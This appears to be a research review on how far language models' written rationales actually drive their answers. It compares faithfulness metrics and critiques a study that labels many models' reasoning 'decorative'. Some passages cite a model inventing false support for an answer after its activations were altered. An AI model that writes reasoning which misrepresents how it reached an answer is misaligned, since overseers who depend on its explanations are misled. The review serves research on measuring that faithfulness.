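*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured the necessity and sufficiency of the factors that models cite when they explain a decision. These factors are parts of the input, not reasoning steps. In one task, a model chose one of 13 financial advisers for a client described by 18 characteristics. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. After each decision, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most.

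Pawar and colleagues measured necessity by changing one factor, or deleting one risky passage, and counting how often the decision changed. They measured sufficiency by keeping that factor, hiding or deleting the others, and counting how often the decision stayed the same. They then ranked the three cited factors by each score and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

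The results cover five models, but there are eight sets of results because GPT-5.4 was tested at four levels of reasoning effort. The average correlation in each set ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in the adviser task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. The rankings therefore tended to agree, but only weakly in the adviser task.

In the adviser task, changing a cited factor altered the decision 58% of the time, but keeping only that factor preserved the decision 26% of the time. Many of the factors seem to be necessary but not sufficient, like each switch on the lamp that needs both.

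The correlations probably understate the agreement somewhat. Each score comes from three trials, so it can usually take only four values, and many factors will tie. When there are only three factors to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

The instructions also required the models to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it, and then to give a single ranking. In some cases, the two criteria produced different orders, so no ranking could match both.

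Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, and the model's score for its answer is 1 when all four are present. Three possible explanations each select two features:

| Features selected | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
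| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Features 2 and 3 are best for sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are best for comprehensiveness. Misleading features can't explain this difference, because in this example adding a feature never lowers the score.

The example also shows another weakness of ranking features by individual contribution. Deleting features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so a method that keeps the top two would select features 1 and 2. That pair is the worst of the three on both criteria, even though no feature duplicates another. Feature 1 contributes a great deal in combination with the others but almost nothing with feature 2 alone.

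This kind of proof shows that the two criteria can conflict, but not that they often do. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither is the single correct measure of faithfulness. An explanation that selects some features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Which claim to test should depend on how people will use the explanation.

They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, giving the main reasons for the decision. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. One attribution method, based on Shapley values, assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments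 and recent applications. But the applicant could reduce the score most, by 4 points, by correcting either of the omitted factors.

That example favours measuring what happens when each factor changes alone. But if two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one leaves the penalty in place, so the measure assigns no blame to either. This is the duplicate-step problem. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice's purpose can rule out some measures, but they don't claim that it determines how to treat factors that interact.

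### Is redundancy worth having?

A rationale in which every step is necessary has no protection against mistakes. If it has ten steps, each correct 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all ten are correct only 82% of the time. If the ten steps instead form two separate five-step derivations of the same answer, each derivation is error-free 90% of the time, and at least one is error-free 99% of the time. When both are error-free, no step is necessary, so the safer rationale scores zero on necessity.

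To benefit fully from a second derivation, the model would have to recognise which derivation is right when the two disagree, and their errors would have to be reasonably independent. A second derivation that starts from the same misreading of the question does not protect against that mistake.

Human readers may also need more text than a model does. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) reports an experiment in which people read excerpts from film reviews and guessed whether a model had classified each review as positive or negative. They were right 61% of the time with the shortest excerpts, which contained 10% of the text, compared with 63% for randomly selected text. The benefit of longer excerpts began to level off only at around 40% of the text. The experiment suggests that text a model could do without may still help a person follow its decision,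 although the 2-point difference is small and excerpts from a review are not steps in an argument.

Extra steps can also make the answer worse. Wang and colleagues describe "over-verification" in models that check whether news is real. Reasoning models write more checks than other models, and if a single check suggests that an item is fake, the model tends to call it fake. Suppose each check independently has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging a real story, and one flag is enough for the model to call the story fake. The model would then reject 11% of real stories with four checks and 37% with 15.

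The accuracy figures fit this account, since a bias towards "fake" would lower accuracy more where most items are real. On a dataset with twice as many real items as fake ones, gpt-oss-120b was right 57.1% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-32B 87.0%. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, the difference was only about 4 percentage points. But the two models also differ in knowledge and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to extra checks. A more direct test would be to delete some of gpt-oss-120b's checks at random, have it give a new verdict, and see whether it still labels as many real stories as fake.

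## What can make the scores misleading?

A necessity or sufficiency score doesn't always reflect the reasoning in the steps. A scorer may produce the answer without using the steps, copy it from the text, or respond oddly when a missing step leaves a gap in the text. The score also depends on how researchers split the rationale into steps and measure the change in the answer.

### The scorer may not need the rationale

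If the no-rationale baseline is high, almost any selection of steps will look sufficient and hardly any step will look necessary. Carton and colleagues corrected for this in rationales that are excerpts from the input by calculating how much of the improvement over an empty input comes from the selected words. The same calculation works for written steps, with the question alone as the baseline.

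Write p(all) for the probability of the answer with the full rationale, p(kept) with only the selected steps, p(rest) with those steps deleted, and p(none) with no rationale. Leaving aside limits that keep the scores between 0 and 1, their formulas are:

normalised sufficiency = [p(kept) − p(none)] / [p(all) − p(none)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(all) − p(rest)] / [p(all) − p(none)]

Here are invented figures for three selected steps from each of two rationales:

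| | Hard question | Easy question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(all) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| p(kept) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| p(rest) | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| p(none) | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Sufficiency, 1 − [p(all) − p(kept)] | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensiveness, p(all) − p(rest) | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Before normalisation, the steps for the easy question look more sufficient, but afterwards they look much less sufficient, because they supply only a third of the small amount that the rationale adds.

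Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment that ends "have a good one". It contains no personal attack, so annotators marked nothing in it. The resulting empty excerpt still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, because the classifier predicts "no attack" even when it sees no text. After the scores were normalised against this empty-text baseline, excerpts for the "no attack" class were barely more informative than empty ones. Normalisation also removed most of a large gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims in fact verification. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained, so the baseline can't explain every difference of this kind.

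Normalisation works poorly when the baseline is close to the full score. For the easy question, a measurement error that raised p(kept) from 0.93 to 0.94 would double the normalised sufficiency to 0.67. If p(none) equalled p(all), the score would be undefined. The limits on the scores also hide some harm, because steps that do worse than no rationale score zero, the same as steps that do nothing.

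Models often have an answer before they start to reason. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) interrupted models before the first sentence of their reasoning and after every sentence, added the words "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability of each multiple-choice option. In nearly half of the cases on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, several models ranked the same option highest at every point. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did so on 51% of questions overall and 34.6% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

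The models were usually more accurate when their choice never changed during reasoning, often by more than 20 percentage points, because they tended to settle on answers to easy questions before they started reasoning. When reasoning changed an answer, it corrected more mistakes than it introduced, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning harmed accuracy.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), on 67% of test questions, a forecasting model called EF-32B gave the same answer immediately as it usually gave after reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations predicted the model's answer to a history question with over 90% confidence before the model began reasoning. The model then went through all four options three times.

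The baseline varies greatly between tasks, even for one model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. A single baseline for a collection of tasks would therefore be misleading. Nikankin and colleagues instead exclude the questions that a model answers without reasoning, but their results then apply only to the harder questions.

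A rationale may have an effect even when the baseline is correct. EF-32B's reasoning often concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely. A test that uses probabilities would detect this effect, which counting changed answers would miss.

### The rationale may give the answer away

A rationale can raise the scorer's confidence just by stating the answer. This is especially likely if the model that wrote it could see the correct answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models shown the answer tend to state it early and then write reasoning that leads to it.

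*REV* tries to discount such leaks by comparing the rationale with a sentence that restates the question and answer and explains nothing. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One trained model predicts the answer from the restatement alone, and another predicts it from the restatement and the rationale together. The score is:

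REV = ln P(answer | rationale and restatement) − ln P(answer | restatement)

If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, the score is 0.41. A rationale that adds nothing to the restatement scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

The weakness is that the restatement also contains the answer. If the restatement alone gives the answer a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale can add only 0.01. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, show that this happens with true-or-false questions. They propose a method with three stages:

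1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. Such a model is unlikely to follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
2. Rewrite those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" also becomes "The answer is False", for example.
3. Train a larger model on the original and rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is this model's log-probability for the answer minus that of a model that sees only the question.

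They tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had written relevant facts for each question, for instance that people can ride horses. "Plain gain" in this table is the same calculation as RORA without the correction for leaks:

| Rationale | Plain gain | REV | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
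| Facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its log-probability, so a plain gain of 0.673 is nearly the maximum. REV gives the bare answer its highest score and the useful facts its lowest. RORA gives nearly the same score to the facts with and without the answer attached, and scores both well above the two empty rationales.

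RORA also ranked four models' rationales in the same order as human raters did, while REV gave its highest score to the model that people rated lowest. For individual rationales, though, RORA's correlation with human ratings was only 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA's scores also depend on the strength of the penalty in the third stage. If the penalty is too strong, the model unlearns useful content along with the leaks, and all the scores fall towards zero.

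RORA is harder to apply to mathematics. It looks for words that reveal the answer across a whole dataset, such as "true". By contrast, the number 228 reveals the answer to the garden problem but is irrelevant to most others. Mathematics problems also have no short list of alternative answers for the rewriting stage.

### How much do leaks matter in longer reasoning?

Later experiments suggest that explicit statements of the answer have little effect on accuracy for multiple-choice questions. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave finished rationales to recent Qwen and Gemma models. Removing every sentence that declared the answer, 3% to 11% of the words, changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point in the setting they examined. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the scorer chose that wrong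 option only about 6% to 8% of the time.

But scrambled rationales helped too. On 1,500 examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the results were:

| Rationale shown | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 100% |

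Rationales with their words shuffled still provided more than half of the benefit. Wikipedia passages on the same topic provided almost none, so the rationale's words contain specific evidence about the answer. Whole-rationale sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that the scorer follows the reasoning from one step to the next. This remains true after removing the sentence "the answer is C", because the other words are still evidence for C.

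Leaked answers may matter more in competition mathematics. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split rationales into ten parts and showed growing portions to weaker models. When the weaker models had to answer immediately on AIME problems, 94.5% of their first correct answers came when the portion shown already contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before the answer appeared, which is consistent with the weaker models already knowing some of the answers.

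The AIME figure doesn't prove that the models copied the answer, because a derivation is usually complete by the time it states the answer, and the models could have used either one. The test for leaks also looks for the correct number anywhere in the text, so it could flag a number such as 12 that appears earlier for an unrelated reason. Deleting only the final result from the derivation would be more informative.

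Leaks may matter less when comparing models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) ranked 12 reasoning models by how well two small models could finish problems when given growing portions of the reasoning models' rationales. Rankings based only on the portions before the correct answer first appeared had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original rankings. However, a leak could still affect the score for any single rationale.

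None of these methods solves the problem of shortcut steps, where a useful result, such as "918 − 690 = 228", can also reveal the answer.

### Deletion can create text the scorer isn't used to

The removal tests assume that the scorer processes shortened text the same way as normal text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains what goes wrong if it doesn't. "Out of distribution" means unlike the data a model was trained on.

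In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank and records the change in the model's prediction. The model never saw a blank in training, so its prediction for one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose two versions of the model both rate "wonderful" as 97% likely to be positive, but one rates the blank at 90% and the other at 10%. The word's importance is then 0.07 in the first and 0.87 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

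Hase and colleagues address this problem by including in each training batch both the original texts and copies with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. But it requires retraining, so it can't be used to test a model as it stands, and retraining a large language model for this purpose would be expensive.

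Written steps raise a similar problem. In the garden rationale, the lawn is 25 by 32 in step 3 and 23 by 30 in step 5, and step 4 contains the objection that explains the change. Deleting step 4 leaves an unexplained contradiction. If the scorer then becomes less confident, the cause could be the missing reason or the contradiction. Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting a step, or replacing it with filler, usually disturbed the model's activations at later steps more than paraphrasing it did. This comparison doesn't separate the two causes either, because a paraphrase keeps the information that deletion removes.

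*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses a gentler edit than deleting words, called soft masking. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and soft masking sets some of these to zero at random, according to the importance that an explanation gives the word. If the importance is 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps about 80% of the numbers and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 20%.

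To check whether this was an improvement, they counted how often each test preferred a real explanation to a random one:

| | Ordinary deletion | Soft masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Soft masking did better, but a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the figures below 50%. The real explanations may also have been poor, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed.

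The two kinds of edit can also support different conclusions about how much two models differ. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) reports each score divided by the score of a random explanation. With deletion, the comprehensiveness of explanations for French text was 1.51 for a French model and 1.06 for a multilingual one, but with soft masking it was 1.10 for both.

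### Comparing explanations with random selections

If any deletion makes a scorer less confident, a large drop in confidence is weak evidence that the particular words or steps deleted were important. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. It keeps the 20% of words that the explanation ranks highest and calculates their normalised sufficiency. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that score lower.

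They also use two kinds of edit. One deletes the other words, and the other replaces them with words from unrelated examples, leaving out words that suggest a particular label. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive":

| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
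| --- | --- | --- |
| Text shown | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty tested two ways of ranking words, by attention weights and by gradients, on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 deletion settings, the explanation did worse than random, with a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these 18 used gradients, which often picked out words like "a" and ignored the adjectives. However, nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so those nine explanations may have been no worse than random.

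The choice of edit sometimes reversed the conclusion. For attention weights from Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Switching between deletion and replacement moved an explanation across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence in five of 28 comparisons. A third edit, replacing words with a special "unknown" token, reduced the win rate for GPT-2's attention weights on film reviews from 59.8% to 12.9%.

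They recommend reporting at least two kinds of edit and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which edit is right, and all the edits could be misleading in the same direction. A win rate shows how often an explanation beats chance but not by how much, so they also report effect sizes.

### Random baselines for reasoning steps

The evidence for written steps is more limited. Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ERASER's comprehensiveness score on the reasoning of ten models across six tasks. The results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these ERASER's was positive and ICE's wasn't. For Llama-70B on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but ICE's win rate was only 19%, so removing random text must usually have been at least as damaging. The number of disagreements depends partly on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for ERASER and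 55% for ICE.

In a preliminary test, they also calculated necessity and sufficiency for words and for steps on 50 grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Necessity, words | Necessity, steps | Sufficiency, words | Sufficiency, steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

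Of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-7B has the lowest necessity for words but nearly the highest for steps. In a further test of three unnamed models on 500 problems, two scored 0.86 on necessity × (1 − sufficiency). The third scored 0.01 but was the most accurate, at 95%.

These step-level tests only delete steps or keep a subset of them. They have no equivalent of replacing words with natural alternatives, so they don't check whether the results depend on the kind of edit, and that check is the main reason for using ICE. The closest equivalent for steps would be resampling sentences, as Macar and colleagues do.

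### The choice of scorer

A stronger scorer usually needs fewer of the steps, but its sufficiency scores are not always higher. Carton and colleagues found that, on five of six datasets, passages marked by people were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested, than for logistic regression or random forests.

How much the scorer matters depends on the task. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, several weaker models read the same rationales for AIME problems and had almost identical accuracy at every point. On MMLU-Pro, their accuracy differed even before they saw any reasoning, which is the baseline problem again.

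Sufficiency scores also depend on whether the scorer may continue the reasoning before answering. When Cheng and colleagues allowed models to continue on AIME problems, 88.1% of the first correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the text, compared with 5.5% when the models had to answer immediately. The same early part of a rationale can therefore be sufficient under the first rule but not the second.

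Rankings are more stable than the scores. Roytburg and colleagues found that rankings of the 12 reasoning models from two small scorers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had a correlation of 0.90. Rankings from a somewhat stronger scorer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, had correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 with these. So a small scorer may be adequate for comparing whole models. This result doesn't extend to individual steps, because averaging over thousands of rationales removes many differences that matter for a single one.

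### How the text is split and how much is kept

Splitting one step into two can change the necessity score without changing a word of the rationale. Suppose that a rationale for the garden problem has two steps:

1. The garden is 918 square metres, and the lawn is 690 square metres.
2. The path runs just inside the edge.

With both steps, the scorer gives 228 a probability of 0.90. Deleting step 1 lowers the probability to 0.10 and changes the answer, but deleting step 2 has no effect. Suppose a researcher then splits step 1 at the comma. Deleting either half lowers the probability to 0.30, which also changes the answer.

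| | Step 1 whole | Step 1 split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary steps | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Average contribution | 1.10 | 0.73 |

The rationale now has a higher share of necessary steps but a lower average contribution per step, because the same total is spread over three steps.

Splitting a step can remove its necessity by creating the duplicate-step problem. For example, suppose the step "The path takes 2 metres off both ends, so the lawn is 23 by 30" is split in two. If the scorer can solve the problem with either half missing but not with both missing, the whole step is necessary but neither half is.

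Scores may depend on how the text is split, and researchers split it differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues use sentences, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses double line breaks, and Cheng and colleagues use ten segments regardless of length. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Basu and Chakraborty found a necessity of 0.13 for words and 0.80 for steps, which suggests that the unit can affect the score a great deal, although words and steps differ in more than size. Zhao and Aletras (2024) suspect that much of the difference they found between French and multilingual models comes from how each model breaks words into pieces.

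The scores depend on how a rationale is split into steps, and using the same splitting rule for every model only partly solves this problem. A model that writes long sentences will have fewer and larger steps than one that writes short sentences, so some of the difference in their scores will come from style. It is safer to check whether a conclusion holds under two ways of splitting the text.

The number of steps kept matters as well. Keeping three steps retains 60% of a five-step rationale but only 6% of a 50-step one. In Basu and Chakraborty's results for GPT-2 on German text, the better explanation depends on the share of words kept:

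| Share of words kept | Win rate, attention | Win rate, gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 42.0% |

Gradients score better than attention at a rationale size of 10% but worse at 20% and 50%. Reporting scores across the whole range of sizes avoids having to choose one, but averaging them into a single number would hide this reversal.

### How the change is measured

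A method can count changed answers or measure changes in probability, and the two can disagree about which steps matter. Here are invented figures for deleting one step from each of two rationales, where the question has two possible answers:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Answer changes? | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step A | 0.99 | 0.60 | No | 0.50 |
| Step B | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.08 |

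Suppose removing step A lowers the scorer's confidence far more than removing step B, but only removing step B changes the answer. A test that counts changed answers would treat only step B as necessary. Such a test ignores large effects that don't change the answer and exaggerates small ones that do. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but some commercial models don't report them, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated answers.

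Scores can also mislead when probabilities are close to 1. Suppose deleting a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9999 to 0.999. The step's contribution is only 0.0009, so it looks redundant, yet the chance of a wrong answer has risen tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. When the scorer already gives an answer a probability near 1, the contributions of the supporting steps may differ too little to rank them reliably.

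One remedy is to use log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which fall from 9.21 to 6.91 in this example, a clear difference of 2.30. But log-odds magnify tiny errors in the scorer's probabilities, and a model that reports 0.9999 may not be right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

### A false rationale can score well

None of these corrections makes the scores measure truth. Suppose that a model solves the garden problem like this:

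1. The garden is 918 square metres.
2. The lawn is 25 by 32, which is 800 square metres.

The model answers 118, which is wrong because the lawn is 23 by 30. A scorer that reads both steps also answers 118, and it can't do the subtraction if either step is deleted. Judged against the model's own answer, the rationale is therefore sufficient and both steps are necessary.

*REV* states that its metric can give a positive score to a rationale for a wrong answer, as long as the rationale supports that answer with new information. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is factual. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the experimenters altered a Gemma 2 model's activations to push it towards answering "yes" to a question about sport. The model changed its answer and invented support for it, writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. That false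 statement could well be both necessary and sufficient for a scorer that accepted it.

Requiring the correct answer would exclude these cases, but not rationales whose false steps happen to lead to the right answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found errors in about 20% of the rationales that reached the correct answer. Some of those errors may be in redundant steps, which a necessity score would at least flag as unnecessary. Others, such as two mistakes that cancel out, may be in steps the scorer relies on, and only a separate check of each step's correctness would find them.

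## Do the scores show whether a model uses its written reasoning?

A model may rely on its rationale, or it may write one to accompany an answer it would have given anyway. Basu and Chakraborty use necessity and single-step sufficiency to tell these cases apart in 16 models, including several available only through a company's interface. They conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning and only a few use the reasoning they write.

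### Sixteen models, one sentence at a time

The models did up to six tasks: judging film reviews, solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), sorting news by topic, and answering medical, commonsense and science questions. For each answer, Basu and Chakraborty split the rationale into sentences and queried the model again with each sentence deleted in turn, with each sentence alone, and with the sentences in three shuffled orders. A six-sentence rationale therefore requires 15 more answers, and testing one model on one task costs about $1–2.

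Their score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If deleting two of six sentences changes the answer and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. Some of the results were:

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Score, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths | Score, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
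| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.034 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

They also told the models to answer 100 questions per task directly, without reasoning. Comparing the two accuracies gave three classes, with this many combinations of model and task in each:

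| | Reasoning adds over 20 points of accuracy | Reasoning adds less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity above 20% | Genuine (7) | None |
| Necessity of 20% or less | Scaffolding (6) | Decorative (9) |

Basu and Chakraborty's main example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics. The model was right 96% of the time with reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting a sentence of that reasoning almost never changed its answer. They infer that the model needs to write something but the particular steps are interchangeable.

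### When the question is enough

The prompts for film reviews contain the review as well as the sentences being tested, so a model that can classify the review without reasoning will tend to repeat its answer whichever sentence it is given. Three models could do this. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate without reasoning than with it, and GPT-OSS-120B was only 6 points less accurate without it. Their single-step sufficiency of 91% to 99% is about what one would expect if they ignored the sentence.

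"Decorative" may be a fair description of these rationales, since they didn't make the answers more accurate. But the comparison with direct answers already shows that, and the step scores add little. A decorative rationale can still be an accurate account of why the model gave its answer. A model might classify "very, very slow" as negative because of the word "slow", and then correctly give that as its reason.

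A more informative experiment used invented reviews, some with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Necessity was higher with conflicting cues than with a single cue: 28% versus 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 35% versus 3% for Claude Opus, and 30% versus 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. Each comparison uses the same model and procedure, so the reviews probably explain the difference. The steps may matter more when a model has to combine conflicting evidence, or a mixed review may make its answer so unstable that any edit can change it. Deleting an irrelevant sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

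### Scores below chance

o4-mini has the highest score in the study, but its sufficiency on film reviews is hard to believe. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would match the original about half the time, and the model could also see the review. Yet it matched in only 1.6% of cases. If it answered every time, it must have contradicted itself in the other 98%. Shuffling the sentences, which removes no information, changed 91% of its answers.

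A simpler explanation is that many replies contained no usable answer and the scoring counted them as changed answers. This would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are blank and the other 10% all keep the original answer. Its necessity would be 90%, its sufficiency 10% and its score 0.81, even though no step had any effect.

Basu and Chakraborty take the last sentiment word in a reply as the answer, or the last number in mathematics, but give no rule for replies that contain neither. There are several reasons to expect such replies from o4-mini. They used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, where rate limits cut short one of its evaluations, and they moved another test from film reviews to mathematics to avoid Azure's content filter. The model also produces hidden reasoning before it replies, and this counts towards its maximum output length,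 so a limit suited to a one-word answer could leave no room for the answer. They don't report the limit, but they offer the raw replies on request, and counting the blank ones would show how often this happened.

They had already found one error of this kind in their program for reading news topics, which checked for the word "world" first and so often picked up a passing mention instead of the answer. Correcting it raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published results on the same task, 36% accuracy and 76% necessity, resemble Claude's before the correction. Basu and Chakraborty attribute them to wrong conclusions that the model really reached. That is possible, but few capable models would find it so hard to sort news into four topics.

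The mathematics results for DeepSeek-R1 also leave unclear whether the model could reason afresh. A reasoning model that can see the problem and has room to work should solve most grade-school problems, whichever sentence accompanies them. A sufficiency of 5.7% suggests that the model had to answer immediately, or that its reply ended partway through its reasoning and the program took the last number as the answer.

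Other studies report much weaker effects. Zhai and colleagues found that single deletions rarely changed the answer, and this held for DeepSeek-R1 and at every level of difficulty on MATH-500. They had a separate judge model produce the answer, which avoids the problem of unfinished replies. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a reasoning chain lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Neither result is about o4-mini, so that model could still be an exception.

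Kimi's results are inconsistent in the opposite direction. It supposedly solves only 2% of mathematics problems without reasoning, but 91% of the sentences in its rationales were each enough, when given with the problem, for it to reach its original answer again. Its rationales averaged five or six sentences, so some of those sentences must have been opening steps, far from the result. To check whether the format was at fault, Basu and Chakraborty tried three direct prompts, two of which demanded exactly one word. Kimi scored 0% on all three, for film reviews as well as mathematics. They conclude that the model can't answer without reasoning, but a score of 0% on a two-way choice is a sign of missing answers. If Kimi can solve most of the mathematics problems directly, its reasoning there would count as decorative instead of scaffolding.

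Much of this would be resolved by one extra prompt that uses the same template but leaves out all of the rationale's sentences. This would give a no-rationale baseline measured under the same conditions as the step tests.

### Training and redundancy as explanations

Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for solving reasoning problems, makes models use their steps. Their comparison has two problems besides the doubts about o4-mini. The DeepSeek models they tested are distilled versions, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output and not by reinforcement learning. They also count Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model trained without reinforcement learning, although xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model. They based that label on the model's behaviour, so the label can't also be evidence that training explains the behaviour.

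They also reject redundancy as an explanation for low necessity, but their argument is mistaken. They say GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require a thousand separate lines of reasoning, when two can bring necessity to zero. They make the same mistake in reading MiniMax-M2.5's 37% as about three lines. Necessity could also average 37% if 37% of reviews had a single line in which every step was needed and the rest had two or more. Similarly, 0.1% could mean that one review in a thousand had a single line.

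Basu and Chakraborty prove that their score reflects the causal effects of steps, but the proof assumes that a model treats the shortened text as a genuine rationale. That assumption would fail if the model gave a blank reply, if a deletion left a contradiction in the text, or if the model reasoned afresh from the question.

### Putting an error into the reasoning

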